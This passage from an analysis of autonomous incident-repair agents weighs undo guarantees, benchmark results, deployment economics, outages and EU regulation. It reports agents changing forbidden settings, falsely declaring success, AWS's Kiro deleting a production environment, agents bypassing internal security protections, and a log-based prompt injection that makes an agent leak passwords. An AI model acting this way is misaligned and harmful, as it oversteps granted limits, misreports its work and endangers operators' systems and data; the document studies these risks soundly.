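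The two results disagree less than they seem to. On the benchmark with 18 problems, the measured difference was zero, but the true effect could be up to 30 points in either direction, a range that overlaps with the 8 to 70 points from AIOpsLab. Across both benchmarks, agents repaired 18 of 31 problems with undo and 12 without, a gain of 19 points with an interval from −5 to 41. Undo probably helps on a mix of problems like this one, but 31 problems are too few to be sure.

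### Newer models, with and without undo

In May 2026 Clark and colleagues, some of whom had also built STRATUS, published results from SREGym, their benchmark of 90 failures. They compared STRATUS with two general coding agents, Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, neither of which has STRATUS's undo system. Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet environment and three times with background noise (brief, unrelated disturbances).

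| Agent and model | Repaired, quiet | Repaired, noisy | After a wrong diagnosis, quiet | After a wrong diagnosis, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% | 61.5% | 44.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% | 54.1% | 60.4% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% | 34.6% | 39.1% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% | 21.7% | 24.6% |

Clark and colleagues credit undo and retry for the highest figure in the table, 78.5 percent. They didn't run STRATUS without undo, so the closest comparison is with Claude Code on the same model. Out of 270 runs, STRATUS succeeded in about eight more than Claude Code in the quiet environment, which is well within chance, and about 41 fewer in the noisy one. The choice of model mattered far more than undo did. With Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as its model, STRATUS repaired only about 40 percent of the failures.

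Undo should help most after a wrong diagnosis, when the agent's first repair is likely to fail. In those cases, STRATUS beat Claude Code by 7 points in the quiet environment but trailed it by 16 points in the noisy one. Its average number of attempts also fell from 3.82 in the quiet environment to 1.61 in the noisy one, where Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time. An agent can try again after an undo only if it has time left. STRATUS may also have undone some correct repairs in the noisy environment, because an unrelated crashed pod can make STRATUS's health check fail and trigger an undo.

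STRATUS did best on familiar problems. In the quiet environment, it repaired 83 percent of the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues had carried over from AIOpsLab and ITBench, while Claude Code repaired 72 percent. On 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as faulty disks and combinations of faults, Claude Code repaired 74 percent and STRATUS repaired 59 percent. With noise, Claude Code repaired 77 percent of these 13 and STRATUS repaired 31 percent.

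Part of the reason may be that STRATUS also undoes partial improvements. In a metastable failure, the agent may have to correct the retry settings, lift a limit on processors and restart the services. If it does only one of these, the checks fail and STRATUS undoes a correct step. Nobody has compared this strict test with the published no-regression rule, so this explanation is a guess.

### Do newer benchmarks penalise unsafe repairs?

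A repair can pass AIOpsLab, ITBench or SREGym even if it damages something the benchmark doesn't check. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 look more closely at side effects, though neither tested STRATUS.

In Incident-Arena, agents have an hour to repair one of three applications: a workplace chat system, an online shop or a business-management system. After the agent finishes, the benchmark keeps customer traffic running for three minutes and measures speed and errors. It also restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the agent changed only permitted settings and left protected data intact. A repair must pass all of these checks to count as successful.

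Fu and colleagues ran ten models on 20 tasks, for a total of 3,000 runs. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed about 64 percent of the time. In 448 of the 1,948 failures they analysed, the agent had changed a setting that the task didn't allow it to change. Giving the models more time to reason made little difference. For the eight models with five effort levels, the pass rate rose from 39 percent at the lowest level to 44 percent at the highest, while the cost more than doubled.

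Many agents found the right repair and then spoiled it. In 1,638 runs, the agent made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those runs failed, 329 of them on a safety check. In 145 cases, the agent had moved a maintenance job to another time that was still unsafe. In 38, it had set the limit on database connections correctly and then raised it too far. Agents that made no more changes after completing the repair passed 70 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for those that kept making changes.

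Undo could help here, because an agent could checkpoint the working repair and return to it if a later change did harm. But its commit test would have to detect the harm, and an excessive connection limit may cause no trouble until traffic rises. In another 782 failures, the repair was in place when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. A test run immediately after the repair would have missed those failures too.

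Fu and colleagues also showed that a brief check can mislead an agent. They altered one task so that an outside program restored the fault about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported success because a test write happened to succeed before the fault returned. A commit test that relied on one such write would have kept the failed repair.

Tian and colleagues penalise unsafe actions less in SRE-Marathon, the benchmark with about sixty faults in an hour. An agent earns up to 100 points for grouping alerts, locating faults and repairing them. It loses half its score if it attempts a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole test environment, but no agent attempted one. Harm to users and actions outside the affected services appear in separate columns and don't lower the score.

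This can rank an agent that harms users above one that helps them. RAG, an agent that plans its repairs in a single model call, scored 23.5 with Kimi K2.5, although users had 50 percent more failed or slow requests than when nobody intervened. OpsMem scored only 21.0 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, while users had 23 percent fewer such requests than when nobody intervened. ORBIT scored about 26 without making any repairs. The best score was 41.3, and no agent repaired more than 2.4 percent of the faults while they were active.

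SRE-Marathon removed each fault after only four to twelve minutes. STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem on AIOpsLab, so it would often have been too slow to repair a fault in time. When Tian and colleagues injected only five faults and left them in place until the end of the run, the ReAct agent repaired half of them, compared with under 1 percent in the full test. These shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the improvement isn't due to the lighter load alone.

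### How to measure regression itself

Chen and colleagues warn that agents without undo "can leave the system in worse states than the original error state", which is the harm the no-regression guarantee is meant to prevent. Their evaluation of STRATUS covers success rates, times, steps and costs, but it doesn't count how often any agent left the system worse off, with or without undo. The poor results of retrying without undo are only indirect evidence of such harm, because a failed attempt can make the next one harder, for instance by hiding the original cause, without making the service any worse for users.

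Incident-Arena doesn't provide the count either, because it marks both an agent that deletes customer data and an agent that does nothing as failures. SRE-Marathon comes closest by including a run without repairs for comparison, but it has only one such run for each set of faults, and the results are noisy.

A direct test would run the same agent on the same failures with and without undo. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, shows how to keep such a comparison fair. Agents with rollback get an extra tool and an instruction on when to use it, while the others get the same basic prompt with no mention of the tool. A test of repair agents could add a third version that has undo but isn't told about it, to show whether an agent takes bigger risks when it is told it can reverse its changes.

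The researchers would also need several runs of each failure with no repair at all, to learn how the system behaves when left alone. For every run they would record:

- whether each service ended up worse than it began, and worse than in the runs without a repair
- the highest severity during the repair, and the total in severity-minutes, including the time that undo took
- whether any damage appeared hours later, after a restart or under heavier traffic

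The measurements would have to be separate from the alerts and checks the agent uses to decide what to keep. Otherwise, damage that got past the commit test would also be missing from the results. Some test cases should be failures that clear up by themselves, where the right response is to wait.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the ones on STRATUS. Even if none of 13 runs left the system worse, the true rate of harm could be as high as 25 percent. If undo cut the share of harmful runs from 10 to 5 percent, researchers would need about 430 runs with undo and 430 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. At $3.28 a run, the average for GPT-6 Astra in Incident-Arena, the model fees would come to about $2,800.

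## Why the fear of making things worse holds back deployment

Chen and colleagues designed Transactional No-Regression because, in their experience, the risk of "making things worse" is a main barrier to using autonomous agents in high-stakes systems. They offer no survey or other data to support this. Operators may have other reasons for holding agents back. If agents fail to repair most faults, for example, operators won't use them even with a guarantee against regression.

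### A few long outages can outweigh many quick repairs

Suppose engineers working alone take 60 minutes to end an outage, and a company is considering an agent with the following record. All the figures are invented.

| What happens | Share of incidents | Outage without undo | Outage with undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent repairs the fault | 70% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| The agent wastes 10 minutes, then engineers repair the fault | 25% | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
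| The agent makes the failure much worse | 5% | 1,000 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Mean | | 74.5 minutes | 28.25 minutes |

Without undo, the agent is six times as fast as the engineers in most incidents, but it still makes the average outage longer. The 5 percent of incidents that go badly account for 50 of the 74.5 minutes in that average. With undo, a bad case takes 10 minutes for the failed repair, 5 for the undo and 60 for the engineers to fix the system. The average outage then falls to less than half of what it is when the engineers work alone.

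In this example, if undo works in only a third of the bad cases and the rest still last 1,000 minutes, the average is about 59 minutes, slightly less than without an agent. So the limits of undo described earlier do not by themselves rule out an agent.

But a company can let the agent diagnose the fault and leave the repair to people. Suppose the diagnosis cuts the engineers' time from 60 minutes to 35, including when they take over after an agent's repair has failed. An agent that makes repairs then has to beat 35 minutes instead of 60, which requires the undo to work in more than 70 percent of the bad cases. Better diagnosis therefore makes it harder to justify letting agents make repairs.

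The average may also be the wrong measure. If only 1 percent of incidents turned into 1,000-minute outages and the agent failed harmlessly in another 29 percent, incidents without undo would last about 37 minutes on average. An online shop might accept that, but a hospital might refuse because one incident in a hundred would still last almost 17 hours.

A short trial can easily miss the problem. If 5 percent of cases are bad, a company that tries the agent on 20 incidents has a 36 percent chance of seeing no bad case. It would then measure an average of about 26 minutes and conclude that the agent was a great success.

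### Engineers who inherit a failed repair

The example assumes that engineers need 60 minutes for any incident the agent leaves to them. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, gives reasons to expect that they will need longer. The essay responds to Boris Tane, the founder of a company that builds on-call agents, who proposes that agents respond first to every alert and page a person only for problems they can't solve.

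Hochstein expects some teams to do this and expects it to work in many cases. Eventually, though, a complicated incident will be too hard for the agents. They may keep trying repairs instead of calling for help, and make the failure worse before an engineer joins in. The engineers then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed. They may even have to counteract new commands that the agents keep issuing.

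Part of the argument is that agents are hard to predict. An agent that can handle many kinds of failure has to be complex, and people find complex systems hard to reason about when they misbehave. Engineers can usually guess what a colleague would have tried, but Hochstein doubts they can do the same with an agent, and cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents exploited unknown security flaws to get past internal protections and complete their task.

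This is a forecast, and Hochstein gives no example of such an outage. But the forecast contains a point that holds even if the agents do no damage. An agent that solves the easy incidents leaves the hard ones to people, so the engineers' average time on the remainder goes up. If *h* is the number of minutes engineers need for an incident the agent couldn't solve, the mean in the example with undo is:

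*10.25 + 0.3h*

With *h* at 60, this gives the 28.25 minutes in the table. If engineers have instead always taken 45 minutes for the 70 percent of incidents the agent can solve and 95 minutes for the others, their average is still 60 minutes, but *h* is 95 and the mean with the agent is 38.75 minutes. The agent still saves time, but a third less than the company expected. It stops saving time when *h* reaches about 166 minutes.

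Undo is a good answer to Hochstein's scenario if it works, because the engineers are left with only the original fault. They also need a record of what the agent tried and a way to stop the agent from trying again. If the undo is partial, they are left with a system in a state that nobody intended, and *h* could be well above 166.

### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of outages in the United States showed that hasty changes can bring down important systems. According to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), the Federal Aviation Administration stopped all US departures on November 13. Workers in Arkansas had been replacing copper wire with fiber-optic cable, and the new connection flooded an older system with data. Days later, problems at JPMorgan Chase delayed online services at several large banks. Microsoft's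 email, Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency also failed within about a week.

Many people suspected that a cyberattack had caused the outages at US banks and the NSA. Officials denied it, and another explanation spread, that organizations had caused the outages by rushing to patch security flaws found by AI. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces this explanation to three unnamed people, who told the *Washington Sun* what bank executives and the NSA had said privately to members of Congress. Some named sources agree. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked the outages to botched patches. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive also blamed real-time security patching.

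The explanation doesn't fit every case. The aviation failure came from cable work, and Chase mentioned only a "software bug". Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained anything. Patches probably caused some of the outages, but the public evidence doesn't show how many.

Companies are under pressure to patch. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier, and Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. In BNN Bloomberg's *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov, a security executive, says that companies install emergency patches in core systems within hours, often without full testing. These patches change parts of the system that everything else depends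 on.

In all of these accounts, AI found the flaws, and people decided on the patches and installed them. The outages are therefore evidence about hasty repair in general, rather than repair by autonomous agents. An agent would remove the shortage of staff, but it would make changes even faster. If the patches failed because nobody had time to test them, an agent that skipped the same tests would cause the same outages sooner.

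They also show how hard it is to choose a baseline. A patch that takes a bank offline for a morning looks like a regression from the day before, but it may be better than a break-in through the unpatched flaw. A researcher quoted by BNN Bloomberg counted 1,363 flaws that attackers were known to have exploited, about 1.4 percent of the roughly 100,000 disclosed in 2026. Most patches may therefore have prevented nothing. But operators can't tell in advance which patches those will be, and attackers might have exploited a larger share of the flaws if nobody had rushed to patch them.

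### The Kiro incident

An earlier outage did involve an agent. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, a coding agent made by AWS, had contributed to a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and it decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineers, and nobody else had to approve the change.

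Amazon disputes this account. It says the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have led to the same result. The interruption affected, in one region, Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. In its reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief and doesn't mention the reported deletion. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

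The two accounts of the December event can both be largely true. With narrower permissions, the agent could not have deleted the environment. But permissions only determine what an agent can do, and an engineer with the same access might well have chosen something less drastic. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to the live systems that customers use, which suggests that it saw a problem with unreviewed changes as well as with one badly configured role.

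It is unclear whether the no-regression rule would have prevented the outage. STRATUS refuses a deletion that has no undo, so it might have blocked the first command. But the deletion would have had one if the agent had saved the environment's settings. If the new environment had then worked, the agent would have committed the transaction, and the 13 hours in between would have been part of the hidden path.

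### What operators let agents do

Kiro's own engineers now use it to investigate incidents, as Somarouthu (2026) describes in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*. When an alarm opens a ticket, a dispatcher program starts an agent with read-only access to the AWS accounts. One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., an alarm went off for stalled responses from a language model. The agent tested several explanations and posted a diagnosis with supporting evidence 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read it and typed one sentence to say what should happen next.

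Somarouthu reports that 96.9 percent of this agent's tool calls are reads, and that the team can put controls on the rest. For ambiguous cases, the system queries models from three different companies and collects more evidence if their answers differ. Kiro's documentation similarly advises customers never to turn on automatic approval of every action in a production system.

Anthropic gives its agent slightly more freedom. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes how the company's model Claude responds first when the system that builds and tests its code fails. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Most of its repairs are pull requests, proposed code changes that wait for a person to approve them. In one case, 44 tests had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag, a switch that turns a piece of code on or off without a new release, and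 judged that switching it back was safe. A person changed the flag, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the errors had stopped.

A separate agent at Anthropic does change live settings. It releases new code to a small share of traffic, watches for problems, and raises or lowers that share by itself using a feature flag. Someone can reverse the flag in seconds, and the change reaches few users at first. If fear of lasting harm holds operators back, we would expect them to allow autonomy first in cases like this.

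Other teams also tend to stop at the pull request. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that go from an alert to a proposed change without routine human help. Nawaz Dhandala, founder of the monitoring company OneUptime, said on DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that he would now put an agent on call, though he would not have done so six months earlier. His agent would still wake an engineer to review and merge the repair.

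These accounts are consistent with the claim by Chen and colleagues, but they come from companies that sell the products they describe, and they don't separate fear of harm from doubt about the agents' ability. Alex Palcuie, an engineer who keeps Claude running at Anthropic, was more direct about the doubt in a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, and answered the title question with a no.

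Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at collecting evidence. One New Year's Eve, server errors began to rise, and Claude found that about 200 accounts were sending requests with exactly 22 images. It then found about 4,000 accounts created the same way, most of them still unused, and concluded that the errors were a sign of fraud. Palcuie would have treated them as an ordinary bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

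Claude fails at working out causes. Anthropic's servers keep a store of finished calculations, called a cache, so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for each new word. When the cache is lost, the servers have to repeat that work, and on Palcuie's charts the number of requests roughly doubles at the moment the errors start. Claude attributes the errors to a surge in demand and recommends adding servers. Palcuie has corrected it six or seven times. A written note fixes this case but not others in which it mistakes a symptom for a cause.

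Adding servers would probably not make this outage worse, but it would waste money and time while the cache stayed broken, and the no-regression rule would allow the change. So at least one experienced operator keeps the agent away from repairs mainly because its diagnoses are unreliable, which undo would do little to fix. But undo does make it easier to recover from a wrong diagnosis, because the agent can try something else.

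### The cost of keeping people in charge

Refusing to use an agent can also do harm. A company with 100 incidents a year like those in the example would have 6,000 minutes of outage with engineers alone and 2,825 with an agent whose undo works, a difference of about 53 hours. If the service handles emergency calls or hospital records, some of that extra downtime will hurt people.

The harm from not deploying an agent is easy to overlook. A company will hold an inquiry when an agent turns a small failure into a long one, but it is unlikely to hold one when an ordinary outage lasts 50 minutes because an engineer had to wake up and find the right chart.

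People also make failures worse. A Google engineer removed a server by mistake, operators caused many of the outages in Brown and Patterson's sources, and staff installed the patches in November 2026. The experiments described earlier show that repair agents do harm, but they mostly compare agents with other software or with no repair, so they don't show whether an agent does more harm than a tired engineer would on the same incident.

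Delaying repairs becomes riskier as faults are discovered faster. Arun Sundararajan, also at New York University, told ABC News that detection has become dramatically better while correction has not kept pace. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, quoted by Forlini, compares disruptive patching to closing a cracked bridge, which annoys drivers but is better than a collapse. Vendors' figures also suggest that delay is harmful, although they are weaker evidence. AWS says that early users of its incident agent reported repair times up to 75 percent shorter, which is the best result rather than the typical one.

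Engineers at different companies make different mistakes on different days, which gives people one advantage over agents. Thousands of companies may run the same model, so if a popular agent misreads a common symptom, it could damage many systems in the same hour. An agent can therefore have a lower error rate than the engineers it replaces and still create a risk of simultaneous outages that the engineers did not.

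### Liability, security and lost skill

The argument over Kiro was largely about blame. If the permissions were at fault, the engineer who set them is responsible, but if the agent's choice was at fault, the agent's maker may be. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent recommends a repair and a person approves it. Forlini asks whether engineers approved harmful patches carelessly or whether the AI tools had overstated the danger. A no-regression guarantee doesn't settle such disputes, but it requires a log of each command and the state before it, and that log would give both sides better evidence.

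Security is a separate problem. Conference slides published by USENIX describe an attack that exploits the agent's investigation of an incident. The attacker causes an application to write an instruction into its log. When the agent reads the log, it mistakes the text for a command and sends out passwords or customer data. This can happen without triggering an alert or slowing any service, so severity stays the same and the agent commits. Undo can't recall the data. Read-only access offers only limited protection, since an agent that can read secrets and post messages can leak them without changing anything in the system.

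According to the same slides, human approval doesn't work because people accept the AI's suggestions without checking them. One reason to take this seriously is that the 22 engineers at Dhandala's company release half a million lines of code a week and read almost none of it. Human sign-off is a weak safeguard when an engineer is woken at three in the morning to approve a change to code that nobody has read.

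Automation may also leave engineers less able to take over. Kalache (2026) argues in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers safely learn how their systems behave and fail by handling routine incidents. If agents handle those, people will face only the worst incidents, and with less practice. Palcuie shares this worry and adds that engineers have a strong reason to remove the cause of a fault that keeps waking them, but if an agent restarts the service every night without waking anyone, the fault may stay for years.

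In the example, loss of skill would raise *h*, the time engineers need when the agent fails. If *h* doubled from 60 minutes to 120, the mean outage would be 46.25 minutes and the agent would still be worth having. If it tripled, the mean would be 64.25 minutes and the company would have been better off without the agent. Engineers would lose skill slowly, over years in which the agent's record looked excellent. The company could slow the decline by having engineers handle some routine incidents themselves, though some outages would then last longer.

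### What guidance and law require

Official guidance is most cautious about operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and breakers. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document, which is not legally binding, advises operators to understand the risks of AI, use it in these systems only where there is a good case for it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. It also says language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these environments.

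Under that advice, a language model could still help diagnose a fault in a power grid or propose a way to reconnect customers, but a person or a conventional safety system would decide whether to close a breaker. Most of the physical control systems described earlier divide the work this way.

The European Union's binding AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to the Act's introductory text, such components directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health and safety. An agent that controls a data center's fire protection would probably qualify, but one that restarts an online shop's basket service probably would not, even if the shop runs in the same building.

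For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation, design it to record events automatically, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. The people who oversee the system must be able to ignore or reverse its output and to stop it in a safe state. Stopping safely is hard for a repair agent, because halting halfway through an upgrade can leave a service with no running copies.

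The company that uses the system must also assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must report it to the authorities within two days of learning of it.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2027 at the latest, so operators have to check which date applies to them.

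Neither document sets a maximum rate of harm or requires proof that repairs never make things worse. A company could use a no-regression guarantee to help show that it manages risk, but it would have to explain what the severity score leaves out and what happens when undo fails. An agent could also meet the guarantee and still violate the Act because nobody could stop it safely.

### How many incidents a claim needs

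Without a proof that covers the real system, a company has to rely on the agent's record. Suppose the agent handles *n* incidents and harms none of them. If its true rate of harm is *p* and the incidents are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *p*, the company needs enough incidents to push that chance down to 5 percent:

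*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

For a rate of 0.1 percent, *n* is 2,995. The rule of three, a common statistical shortcut, divides 3 by the rate and gives 3,000. One harmful incident raises the number needed to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300.

A company may not need such a strong claim. In the example without undo, the agent breaks even with the engineers if about 3.4 percent of incidents become 1,000-minute outages and the other failures are harmless. Showing the rate is below 3.4 percent takes only 86 incidents without such an outage. Bindschaedler's roughly 160 harmless test incidents would be enough if real incidents resembled them.

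The stronger claim matters when a bad repair could do much more damage. Suppose one could destroy equipment and cause a 30-day outage, or 43,200 minutes. If this happened in 0.1 percent of incidents, it would add about 43 minutes to the average incident, more than the 32 minutes the agent saves when it never does serious harm. A water company or grid operator would need a rate well below 0.1 percent, and showing that would take far more than 3,000 incidents.

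Few organizations can collect 3,000 suitable incidents. A team with 200 a year would need 15 years. In a laboratory, 3,000 runs would cost less than $10,000 in model fees, at the average price of a run with GPT-6 Astra in Incident-Arena. But if those runs repeat 20 test failures 150 times each, they can show only how reliably an agent handles those 20 failures, not how it would handle one that nobody thought to build.

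Companies could pool their records, as long as they agreed on what counts as harm and reported the bad cases honestly. They would also have to watch each system long enough after a repair to notice delayed damage. The agent would have to stay the same while they counted, because a new model can fail in ways the old one did not. If the team with 200 incidents a year changes its model every four months, each version handles about 67 incidents. If none of those repairs causes harm, the team can conclude only that the rate of harm is below about 4.4 percent. That doesn't rule out the 3.4 percent rate at which the agent in the example stops being worth using.
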